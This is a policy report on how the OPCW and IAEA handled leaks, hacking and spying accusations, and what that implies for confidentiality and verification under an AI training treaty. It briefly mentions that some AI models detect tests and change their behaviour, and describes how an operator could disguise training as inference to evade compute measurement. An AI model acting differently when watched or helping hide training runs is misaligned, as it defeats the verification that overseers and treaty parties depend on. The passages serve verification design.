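On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus then held by rebels, and witnesses described a gas attack. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which investigates alleged chemical weapons use in Syria but has no mandate to name the culprit. The team deployed five times between April and October to visit sites, take samples and interview witnesses. In late 2018 it consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Its final report, issued on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

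Much of the argument concerns two yellow gas cylinders found in apartment buildings. If they fell from the air, the attacker was the Syrian government or its Russian allies, since no one else in the area had aircraft. If someone carried them in, the rebels might have staged the scene. An "Engineering Assessment", dated 27 February 2019, judged it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. On about 13 May, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, made up mainly of British academics, posted the assessment's executive summary online.

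The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an investigation that July and appointed outside investigators under the Deputy Director-General. They interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff, and examined emails and other electronic records. The OPCW's six-page *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) came out on 6 February and refers to the two men as Inspectors A and B.

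Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, had worked for the OPCW from 1997 to 2005 and again from 2016. According to the investigators, he helped the Fact-Finding Mission from the command post in Damascus but was not a member of it. He visited some of the sites, helped take samples at a hospital, and later made an inventory of the mission's Highly Protected (most sensitive) information on the cylinders.

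In July 2018 he contacted companies about an engineering study of the cylinders without permission, and the mission's team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. From August he worked on the study with professors at a university and led them to believe that the OPCW had engaged them. In September he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. He assured the official that the university would receive only open-source material.

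He met the professors twice outside the Netherlands while on leave, exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account, and gave them a USB drive. The investigators found documents and images on the drive that were labelled Highly Protected when he handed it over. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

Inspector B first joined the mission in 2018 and went to Damascus, but he never left the command post because he had not finished the training required for field work. He helped write the mission's interim report, raised concerns about a draft, and then agreed in writing to the version that the OPCW released. After his contract ended in August 2018, he kept approaching OPCW staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, including some who had no need to know it. He also wrote to the Director-General to challenge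 the final report. According to the investigators, he was still urging members of the organisation to join his campaign against the final report in August 2019.

### Who sent it to the website?

The investigators never found out who sent the assessment to the website, and concluded that they had too little evidence to say that either man had. Inspector A told officials that he was surprised to see it there but happy that his information was public. He admitted giving it to other people but refused to name them. At least seven colleagues had seen it, and the professors had received drafts, so there were many possible sources. Both men had a duty to cooperate but declined, and by then neither worked for the OPCW.

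The investigators did establish conduct that the policy forbids. Forensic analysis of the drive is strong evidence that Inspector A gave classified files to outsiders. Inspector B's disclosures seem less serious because they went to people inside the OPCW, but he no longer worked there and his secrecy agreement still bound him.

The reasoning on severity is weaker. The policy lists several factors to weigh, including whether the breach was deliberate and how much damage it did. The OPCW called both men's breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious, and said others had damaged the organisation by misusing the assessment to question its competence and credibility. That damage came mostly from the posting, which the investigators could not attribute to either man. The published report doesn't identify any company or country that the disclosures harmed.

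Nor does it mention a penalty for either man or a waiver of immunity. Its remedies were for the organisation as a whole:

- compulsory confidentiality training for all secretariat staff, with an annual signed statement that they understand their obligations
- a review of the confidentiality policy and its procedures manual, including a comparison with six other international organisations
- a review of the code of conduct, to see whether it needed further duties to protect information

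These measures would make it harder for an inspector to claim ignorance of the rules. But both inspectors had signed secrecy agreements and had worked for the OPCW for more than 25 years between them, so ignorance was probably not the problem. None of the measures gave staff a new way to record disagreement with a report before it came out.

### Did the OPCW suppress a dissenting finding?

The inspectors and their supporters describe the same events as an attempt to silence dissent. At an informal meeting of UN Security Council members that Russia convened in January 2020, Ian Henderson, whose name was on the assessment, said by video that the final report contradicted what the team had understood during and after its visits to Douma. WikiLeaks had released further OPCW papers in late 2019. In a June 2018 email, a member of the mission complained that a shortened draft of the interim report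 misrepresented the evidence, partly because the laboratories had found only traces of the relevant chlorine compounds. Another document recorded toxicologists' doubts that chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. In a third, a senior manager told staff to take Henderson's assessment out of a secure registry and remove all traces of it.

The last email is awkward for the OPCW because an official trying to bury an inconvenient finding might have sent it. But removing the assessment from the official file also made sense if it was a private paper that nobody had commissioned, as the OPCW maintains. Henderson's supporters dispute the claim that he did not belong to the mission, and point to mission papers that list him. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, backed their demand for an open hearing of the inspectors' case.

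They also have a point about the procedure. Only the Director-General can authorise staff to disclose confidential information, and the Director-General also opens breach investigations, appoints the investigators, writes the report and decides on penalties. Part IX has no separate route for a leak that embarrasses the Director-General's own organisation. Outside investigators helped, but they worked under the Deputy Director-General and looked only at breaches of confidentiality.

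Arias replied that the two men were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The OPCW also argued that they had seen too little of that evidence, because most of the analysis was done in the last seven months of the investigation, after Inspector B had left and Inspector A had stopped helping the team. Inspector A had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of the three independent experts. Arias said in 2019 that the assessment pointed towards who was responsible, which the Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to decide. He said the secretariat had passed it to a new team that had that mandate.

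That team, the Investigation and Identification Team, reported in January 2023. It considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that the chlorine killed 43 named people. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. Because the team belongs to the OPCW, its conclusion will not satisfy anyone who distrusts the organisation.

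Outside bodies had reached similar conclusions before the leak. In 2018 the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported that a large body of evidence suggested a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the building where most of the victims died. The *New York Times* and Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, made a digital model of the building from photographs and video and also concluded that the cylinder had come from the air. Neither had the OPCW's laboratory results. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressed them to deny the attack to investigators. Together, this is much stronger evidence than the assessment contains for the opposite conclusion.

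But the breach inquiry contributed almost nothing to that conclusion. Investigators can establish that a USB drive held classified files, or that a colleague had no need to know something, but neither finding shows whether a cylinder fell through a roof. Whether an inspector followed the rules is a separate question from whether the inspector's technical findings are correct. The OPCW blurred the distinction by describing the assessment as the product of incomplete information. That criticism of the work may well be fair, but it appeared in a report that did not examine the engineering.

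An AI treaty could face a similar dispute. Suppose inspectors visit an exempted run declared as a medical system, and one of them concludes from the training data that the laboratory is building a general-purpose model. Her superiors disagree, and she gives the data to a university friend for a second opinion. A breach inquiry could rightly find against her within a month, but the other governments would still want to know what the laboratory was training. They would have more reason to worry if they received only the inquiry's findings.

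### The attempted hack of 2018

Less than a week after the Douma attack, the OPCW faced an attempted theft from outside. According to the Dutch defence ministry, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April 2018 with diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the building's wireless network and collecting login details. Dutch intelligence officers stopped them on 13 April, and the government expelled them the same day and made the case public that October. Russia denied that the men were there to attack the OPCW and called the trip routine.

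The OPCW held information that Russia might have wanted. It was investigating Douma and had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury that March. Dutch authorities said the men also planned to travel to Switzerland, where one of the laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW is based. Strict handling at headquarters would not have protected any copies held at the laboratory.

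Part IX of the policy is of little use against this kind of theft because it was written for people who receive OPCW information legitimately and fail to protect it. The usual penalties would not have worked either, since the four men had no jobs at the OPCW to lose, the Dutch government sent them home instead of prosecuting them, and Russia had a seat on the Executive Council. Dutch counter-intelligence stopped the operation. The OPCW has since had to spend more on its defences, and in October 2025 the Executive Council was still reviewing the finances of a special fund for cybersecurity and building security, according to the OPCW.

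## How has the IAEA handled leaks, hacking and accusations of spying?

Restricted IAEA reports reach the press several times a year, and the agency does not seem to have published an inquiry into any of these leaks. The OPCW, by contrast, opened an inquiry and published its findings when an internal document about Douma appeared online. Disputes with Iran have harmed the IAEA more than the leaks have. Iran barred two inspectors in 2025 over some pages they had taken from an enrichment plant, and it accuses the agency of passing information to the governments that have bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Nobody has published evidence that the agency did so.

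### Restricted reports in the press

The Director General's confidential quarterly reports on Iran go to member states shortly before the Board of Governors meets, and journalists often have them the same day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) is dated 4 June, and an Associated Press story about it, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), came out that day. PBS carried an Associated Press story about another report in November 2025, and Newsday carried one about a report from late February 2026. The IAEA sent member states another report on 13 November 2026, and journalists again had it the same day. The Associated Press described it in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

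Iran has complained about leaked IAEA reports for at least two decades. In a letter that the IAEA circulated in 2021, Iran recalled protesting in September 2005 that Western media had published the reports before the Board met. Russia, an ally of Iran, has complained too. In December 2020 Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, quoted Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, saying that "yet another" report on Iran had leaked immediately. After a different leak, according to TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA*, he said that news agencies had received the text within minutes and that the confidentiality regime no longer worked.

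The reports contain details that Iran would rather keep secret. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gave the number of centrifuge cascades installed before the June 2025 war (125) and the estimated weight of Iran's uranium at each level of enrichment. The report was dated 3 September and the Board lifted the restriction on its distribution on 11 September, so a journalist who obtained it on the first day had it eight days before the public. People who leak such reports probably want to influence the debate before the Board meets.

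Some early disclosures may not be leaks. Iran claimed in 2021 that the UN Security Council, which receives some of the reports at the same time as the Board, had released them before the Board decided to. It also complained that the agency marked the reports "restricted distribution" instead of confidential.

Other Board papers stay restricted for longer. According to the National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, the Board adopted a policy for opening its old documents but has never disclosed the policy itself. A staff member said that most documents are released after two years. The arms control law blog that posted the agency's 2014 paper on safeguards also carries the full text of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), although the Secretariat had asked the Board to release only the opening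 parts. The rest includes the estimated cost of safeguards in each country, which ranged from about €24,000 in Bhutan to €18.6 million in Japan. Publishing those figures seems unlikely to harm anyone.

### Has the agency punished anyone?

There is no well-known case of the IAEA punishing somebody for leaking a restricted report. It may have disciplined people privately, but its confidentiality regime is unpublished, so outsiders do not know the penalties or how often the agency has used them.

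The figure in the 2018 report that comes closest to a count of leaks is for "condition reports", internal records of something that had gone wrong. The safeguards department opened 74 that year and closed 11 of them. But these cover quality problems, radiological and industrial safety, and security together, and 41 of them came from internal audits. The 2018 report doesn't show whether any of the 74 involved a leak. The agency said it had analysed the causes and started work to prevent repeats, but it did not mention discipline.

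In 2021 Iran asked the IAEA to promptly investigate a former head of its safeguards department, whom it accused of breaking confidentiality after leaving. Its letter did not describe anything he had allegedly disclosed. Iran also asked whether former officials could still access the agency's website for governments, and proposed a commission like the OPCW's to settle disputes over confidentiality.

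Staff discipline would not apply to most of the likely sources of leaks. The IAEA's staff rules require its employees to keep information confidential, but diplomats from every member state can also read the reports on Iran. Iran asked the Director General to remind governments of their responsibilities and to investigate possible violations. The OPCW's rules require a government to explain how it handled a document, but the IAEA has not said publicly that it has a similar power.

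### Stolen data

In late November 2012 a group using the Iranian name Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 scientists who had worked with the IAEA. It called on them to press for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. An IAEA spokesperson confirmed the theft and said the data came from an old server that the agency had shut down some time before, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012).

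Yukiya Amano, then Director General, told reporters that the agency did not know everything about the incident but was confident that the hackers had not stolen safeguards information (The Jerusalem Post, *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*). The group then published more data, saying this proved it could get at highly sensitive information, and the agency declined to comment on the new claim (The Forward, *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*). Nothing in these accounts shows that the hackers reached inspection data. In 2014 the agency reported that it kept such data on a separate network, which makes Amano's statement more plausible but does not prove that the separation held in 2012.

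A list of experts who have advised the IAEA can be sensitive even if it contains no nuclear secrets, because some of them may not want strangers to know about that work. An AI treaty body would hold similar lists of inspectors and outside specialists, and might be tempted to store them less carefully than training code.

Agency papers have also reached Iran. Israel Hayom (2022) carried a report in May that Iran had used confidential IAEA documents to mislead the agency. A government under investigation can prepare its answers in advance if it knows what inspectors suspect. In 2025 the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, told a press conference that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, according to the Wikipedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran, facing likely condemnation by the Board, had tried to discredit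 Grossi and Israel's envoy to the agency by giving an Iranian news outlet material that it might have obtained by hacking.

These cases bear on Iran's own complaints. If Iran obtained the papers, the agency did have a security problem, but Iran was the one that benefited from it.

### The Parchin arrangement

In July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a "road-map" for settling questions about Iran's past nuclear work. One of two confidential side arrangements covered Parchin, a military site where Iran was suspected of working on nuclear weapons. On 20 August the Associated Press (AP, 2015) published what it described as the original draft of that arrangement. Its source had let a reporter transcribe the whole text but not keep a copy. Two anonymous officials told the AP that the draft did not differ from the final version.

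This is fairly good evidence, with a few weaknesses. The officials were anonymous, and the public could not compare the transcript with an original. The transcript's opening line also calls the country the "Islamic State of Iran", which is not its name. The mistake could have come from the draft or from the copying.

Critics took the arrangement to mean that Iran would inspect itself. Amano called this a misrepresentation in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* and said the arrangements were technically sound and did not lower the agency's standards. He would not release them because he was legally obliged to keep them confidential, as he was with hundreds of similar arrangements with other countries. He also argued that if he broke his word to one government, no country would share information with the agency again (*Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial*, 2015).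 Even the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, told Congress that the administration had not seen the texts, although one of its negotiators later said she had seen provisional versions.

Amano's argument is a good one against publishing on his own initiative. But like the State Department with the exemptions in the Iran deal, he could only assure people that the terms were sound, without citing any of them. The leak did not test his prediction, because the agency had not broken its promise. Iran carried on with the nuclear deal, which took effect five months after the leak.

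An AI treaty body could avoid part of this problem by publishing its standard inspection terms in advance and keeping only site details confidential. Governments and journalists could then check a leaked text against those terms.

### The pages from Fordow

The most specific of Iran's recent complaints concerns Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors kept some pages of the design information questionnaire, the form on which a state describes a facility, after an inspection on 14 May 2025. They took the pages to Vienna when they should have put them back in the agency's working area at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day to express regret for what it called an oversight.

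On 14 August Iran replied that two inspectors had breached its safeguards agreement and objected to their continued designation, the approval that lets an inspector work in the country. The agency called the decision to withdraw their designation unjustified. It said that the pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, and that the incident had involved no breach of confidentiality.

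Both sides agree that the pages left the site but disagree about whether that was a breach. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the IAEA's definition of a breach isn't public. An OPCW inspector who did the same might well have faced an investigation, since the OPCW's policy also covers careless handling. The IAEA had reason to know that paperwork was vulnerable in the field, because in 2018 it had set up a working group on the subject and added a module on it to the introductory course for inspectors.

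The timing made a small mistake look sinister. The pages had been in Vienna for up to twelve days, less than three weeks before Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June. The United States joined the attacks, and the agency expected that Fordow had suffered very significant damage. No public evidence suggests that anyone copied the pages or passed them on, but the agency has not published the independent account of who had them during those days that it would need to convince a sceptic.

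The direct effect on inspections was small, since the agency had 122 inspectors designated for Iran that September. It matters more that Iran could exclude the two inspectors without any finding against them, and that the agency's protest did not get them back.

### Does the agency inform Iran's enemies?

Iran's broader accusation predates the wars. In 2005 it asked the agency to protect its information because of the threat of armed attack on its nuclear facilities. In 2021, after attacks on enrichment and centrifuge plants that many people attributed to Israel, an Iranian nuclear official said Iran would have to limit cooperation unless the agency restricted access to sensitive information, Iran International reported.

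The accusations grew harsher after Israel and the United States bombed the sites. Ynet's *Iran cuts off IAEA access as tensions over bombed nuclear sites deepen* reports that in July 2025 Iran accused the agency of paving the way for the attacks with a critical report on 31 May, which led the Board to find Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, a day before the first strikes. This complaint is about the agency's conclusions and does not depend on a leak. *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), a blog post by a long-standing member of the safeguards staff, calls Iran's accusations against the department unjustified, though its writer is hardly neutral.

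By the autumn of 2026 Iran was alleging that the IAEA had disclosed confidential information. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reported the claim that saboteurs had used information exposed in earlier breaches against sites under safeguards. In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had "in effect, become one of our enemies" and was passing information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) mentioned no evidence for Eslami's accusation, and the IAEA had not responded when the story appeared.

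The sabotage claim could be true but is unproven. Saboteurs could have read the agency's reports, which describe facilities. To show that a leak helped them, Iran would have to identify a detail that they used and could have learned only from the agency, and it has not done so publicly. Israel and the United States also have their own intelligence services and satellites.

They would not have needed a leak to read the reports either, because both are member states with access to the agency's website for governments. Much of what Iran describes as a breach is therefore authorised circulation, which a stricter inquiry into leaks would not stop. Iran's 2021 request that the reports go only to the Board would not have kept them from the United States, which has a seat there.

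Weapons inspectors have been accused of spying before. In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane, and Iraq repeatedly called its inspectors spies. In early 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and had listened to the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq was therefore partly right, although it had also hidden weapons programmes from the inspectors. UNSCOM had withdrawn before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and never went back. Inspections resumed in November 2002 under a new body that employed its own staff.

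The UNSCOM case makes Iran's suspicion more reasonable but does not prove it. It also shows that the head of an inspectorate can sincerely deny spying and be wrong.

### What the cases cost

The harm to inspections bears little relation to how well anyone has established a disclosure.

| Case | Did information get out? | Known effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted reports on Iran | Yes, routinely | Iran threatened in 2021 to limit cooperation |
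| Server theft, 2012 | Yes, scientists' contact details | None |
| Parchin draft, 2015 | Yes, if the transcript was accurate | None |
| Pages from Fordow, 2025 | They left the site; no known disclosure to others | Two inspectors barred |
| Claim that the agency informs Iran's enemies | No public evidence | Part of the dispute over access, alongside the attacks |

The bombing explains most of the loss of access in the last row. The agency stopped its work in Iran in June 2025 for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran's law suspending cooperation followed on 2 July. The IAEA reported that September that, since the attacks began, it had received no accounts of Iran's nuclear material and had entered only one safeguarded site, the Bushehr power plant.

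A state that wants inspectors out can also cite grounds other than confidentiality. In September 2023 Iran withdrew the accreditation of several inspectors in retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States and three European governments, according to This is Beirut. The agency called that decision "extreme and unjustified". When a state does complain about confidentiality, that may not be its real reason for a restriction.

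Even so, a government can withdraw an inspector's designation without proving its complaint, and the agency has no quick way to disprove it. Iran objected to the two inspectors three months after the visit to Fordow. A host state that raised a similar objection during an exempted training run could keep an inspector away until the run had finished.

Attempts to restore access to the bombed sites have failed so far. Iran and the agency reached an agreement on resuming safeguards there on 9 September 2025. Iran declared the agreement terminated that November, after the Board passed another resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

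The agency's estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60%, the most worrying material, therefore dates from 13 June 2025. The stock was then an estimated 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment, at 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify this stock for 17 months.

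In the IAEA report that the Associated Press saw on 13 November 2026, Iran maintained that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities, though it promised to return to full safeguards once conditions allowed. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and again stressed that nobody should disclose or misuse the agency's information. This worry about disclosure is better founded than the claim about Grossi, since a reward of that size could tempt a current or former inspector. The agency replied that it could resume inspections at short notice and urged Iran to consider gradual steps. The press reported Iran's request for confidentiality on the day the agency sent its report to member states.

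## How do AI training secrets differ from chemical and nuclear ones?

A leak from an AI register could do more damage than a leak of nuclear safeguards records, because a trained model is itself information and anyone who copies the files has the model. Journalists who obtained the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran learned how much enriched uranium the country held but did not obtain any uranium. AI also has far fewer developers than the chemical industry has plants, so leaving out their names does less to hide who they are. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no instrument that shows what a training run is for.

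The older treaties are still useful as models, since much the same people would want the secrets. Chemical firms, like AI companies, worry that competitors will learn their processes. Military laboratories make nerve agent to test gas masks, and navies fuel submarines with uranium. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work too. All three fields also involve governments that distrust each other. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the United States and China held their last official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed to resume them only in May 2026.

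### A copied model works

Training produces a model's parameters, or weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it. The developer still has the original and may not notice the theft.

People steal nuclear know-how too. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a subcontractor of the enrichment group Urenco. Pakistan then had to buy parts, build a plant and process uranium, and did not have highly enriched uranium until the early 1980s. Other governments had years to notice the purchases, and some did. They would have much less warning if someone stole an AI model's weights.

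Training methods fall somewhere in between. Whoever steals one must still train a model with it, on chips that a halt would try to monitor, but can skip the large experiments that show which methods work at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed less than the capacity of eight H100 chips to work out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, knows of no way to find every cluster that small. He also notes that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers need big runs to learn which ones hold up. The host of an exempted run will already know this, and someone who reads its code can learn it too.

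A halt would also keep these secrets valuable for longer. A stolen model normally loses much of its value as developers release better ones, but if nobody may train anything larger, it could stay near the frontier for as long as the treaty lasts. A government with stolen weights would also have a model the treaty forbade it to train, so protecting the weights is part of enforcing the halt, much as keeping enrichment plans secret is part of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

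Much of a register entry would be less dangerous to reveal than a model's weights or algorithms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declarations of which chips a company owns from declarations of how it uses them, and only the second kind contains its weights and algorithms. A competitor gains little from a list of data centres. An enemy could use the list to pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases. The nuclear comparison holds for this kind of information, because knowing that a country has 100,000 chips does not give anyone else chips.

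### Few developers make totals revealing

The OPCW publishes the total weight of trade in the less dangerous chemicals. A total usually hides each firm's share, but it gives little protection when there are only two firms. Suppose an AI register publishes only the total computation of all exempted runs, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two parties hold exemptions. The party that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can subtract its own figure to find that the other used 4 × 10²⁵. If it also learns from press reports that its rival's run took about 46 days, it can estimate that the rival had the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed.

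A third participant would help a little, because each party could then work out only the sum of the other two's figures, unless two of them pooled theirs to expose the third. Regular updates can also reveal how much compute a single run used. If the running total rises from 6 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter when only one exempted run was under way, that run used 3 × 10²⁵.

Statistical offices have long dealt with this problem, and they often withhold a total if fewer than three firms contributed to it or if one firm dominates it. A register could also publish a range. If it reported only that the total was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the party that used 2 × 10²⁵ could conclude only that the other had used less than 8 × 10²⁵. But outsiders would also learn less about whether the exemptions were becoming excessive.

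Leaving out company names would not help much either. The OPCW's coded plant data stay anonymous because there are thousands of plants. Belfield counts only five to ten companies doing frontier training, so people in the industry could probably guess which company an entry referred to from the run's purpose, size and starting month. The chemical treaty has the same problem when the group is small. Specialists widely believe that the unnamed "State Party" that declared chemical weapons is South Korea.

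The small number of researchers who matter to frontier AI development makes inspection easier. Scher puts it in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview or monitor. He expects that advantage to shrink if AI systems take over the research.

### Inspectors cannot weigh a purpose

Nuclear inspectors can settle many questions with instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. No comparable measurement would distinguish a medical AI model from a general-purpose one.

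Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a test of an AI model can show that it has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. A nuclear inventory lists the type, quantity, form and location of the material at a site. Its closest AI equivalent would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers this sound in principle but hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the power to demand it. Such a list would show how much a site could compute but not what it was computing.

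Even the amount of computation is harder to verify than the weight of a chemical or nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that training a model and running a finished one use the same basic arithmetic. An operator might disguise training by making it 20% slower, so that measurements such as power use look like those of a model answering questions. Chips also often repeat operations during training to save memory, and an operator could hide other work among these extra operations.

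Sarin made to test gas masks can also kill people, but a low cap on quantity limits the harm someone could do by lying about its purpose. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a large AI training run from its code and data, which are among the things that would do the most harm if they leaked.

### Checking a run without taking its secrets

A treaty body might not need to hold the secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. People working on nuclear arms control have long wanted something similar. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), American and Russian treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers partly because it is hard to inspect a warhead without revealing its design.

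The simplest method is to let inspectors read the code at the data centre and leave with only their conclusions. Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often make up for immature technology, but they think governments may one day consider such code as sensitive as the location of their nuclear weapons. Although the OPCW leaves process diagrams locked up at the plant for similar reasons, a good engineer might be able to remember a training method that can be stated in one sentence.

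Partial re-running would keep the code from the inspectors altogether. It could work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves the model at intervals, along with the data, settings and random numbers needed to repeat each stretch.
2. The developer gives the inspectors a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short string computed from the file, which changes if the file changes but does not let anyone reconstruct it.
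3. The inspectors later choose some stretches at random, and the developer takes the files for those stretches to a secure data centre that both sides trust.
4. Computers there check the files against the hashes, repeat the calculation and report whether the result matches what the developer saved.

Inspectors can also require the initial weights to come from an agreed set of random numbers. Scher and Thiergart suggest this to stop a developer from splitting one big run into several small ones. For an exempted medical run, it would also help to show that the laboratory had not started from an existing general model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check that reruns a few layers of a model for a few steps inside protected hardware. The hardware returns only "pass" or "fail", allowing for small numerical differences.

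Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer who falsified 0.1% of the records, however many records there are. If 1% are false, about 300 checks give about the same chance. But if only one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have only about a 0.3% chance of finding a false one. Sampling would therefore be much better at exposing a developer who invented much of a run than one who needed to hide a single short stretch.

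Cankaya and colleagues also designed a device that would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the host could monitor the connection to the inspectors to check that nothing else was sent. Nobody has built it, but its designers think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

### How much should an answer reveal?

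Baker and colleagues describe a range of possible outputs, from a single yes or no about compliance to unlimited intermediate results. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers carry at most a thousand bits. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion, so nobody could steal the weights that way. Smaller secrets are more exposed, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one value among 1,024, which might be a training setting that took the developer months to find.

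The host can protect itself by reading the test program beforehand and checking how much information leaves the secure site. But a host that knows the test in advance may find a way to cheat it. Very short answers also make disputes harder to resolve. If the test returns only "fail", other governments cannot tell a violation from a software fault, and the host does not know what to explain. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues mention allowing a fixed amount of extra information, such as which part of the declaration needs another look.

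An AI auditor could ask follow-up questions as a human auditor can, but the operators could wipe its memory of the answers afterwards. Scher's list of 28 possible checks includes a similar idea, in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports only findings about compliance. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the system had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

### How soon could this work?

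The estimates below come from 2024 and cover the time needed to design a method and put it into use.

| Method | What the inspectors learn | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of each run, kept by the operator | Nothing until a check takes place | Under 1 year |
| Partial re-running | Whether the sampled stretches match | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Only the agreed answers, if its security holds | 1–6 years |

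Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their figures, which assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort. Both estimates depend on when that effort starts. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific research problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. One exception was research on tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, which received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, roughly the price of 130 H100 chips.

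*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and places those that a treaty would most need, including proof of how a model was trained, among the ones that still require research. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on on-site inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers. That would mean trusting more people with secrets than the technical methods might eventually require.

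Some of the methods closest to being ready would not help with exemptions. For example, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't train a large model together. Existing technology could do this. But an exempted run is a large training run that the treaty allows, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are training.

Re-running the training can show that the declared code and data produced the declared model, but not that the model is safe. Somebody still has to choose a question that captures the purpose of the exemption. If the agreed question is whether at least 99% of the training data are medical, a laboratory with ten trillion words of data could truthfully answer yes and still train on a hundred billion words of something else.

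## Which tiers would an AI exemption register need?

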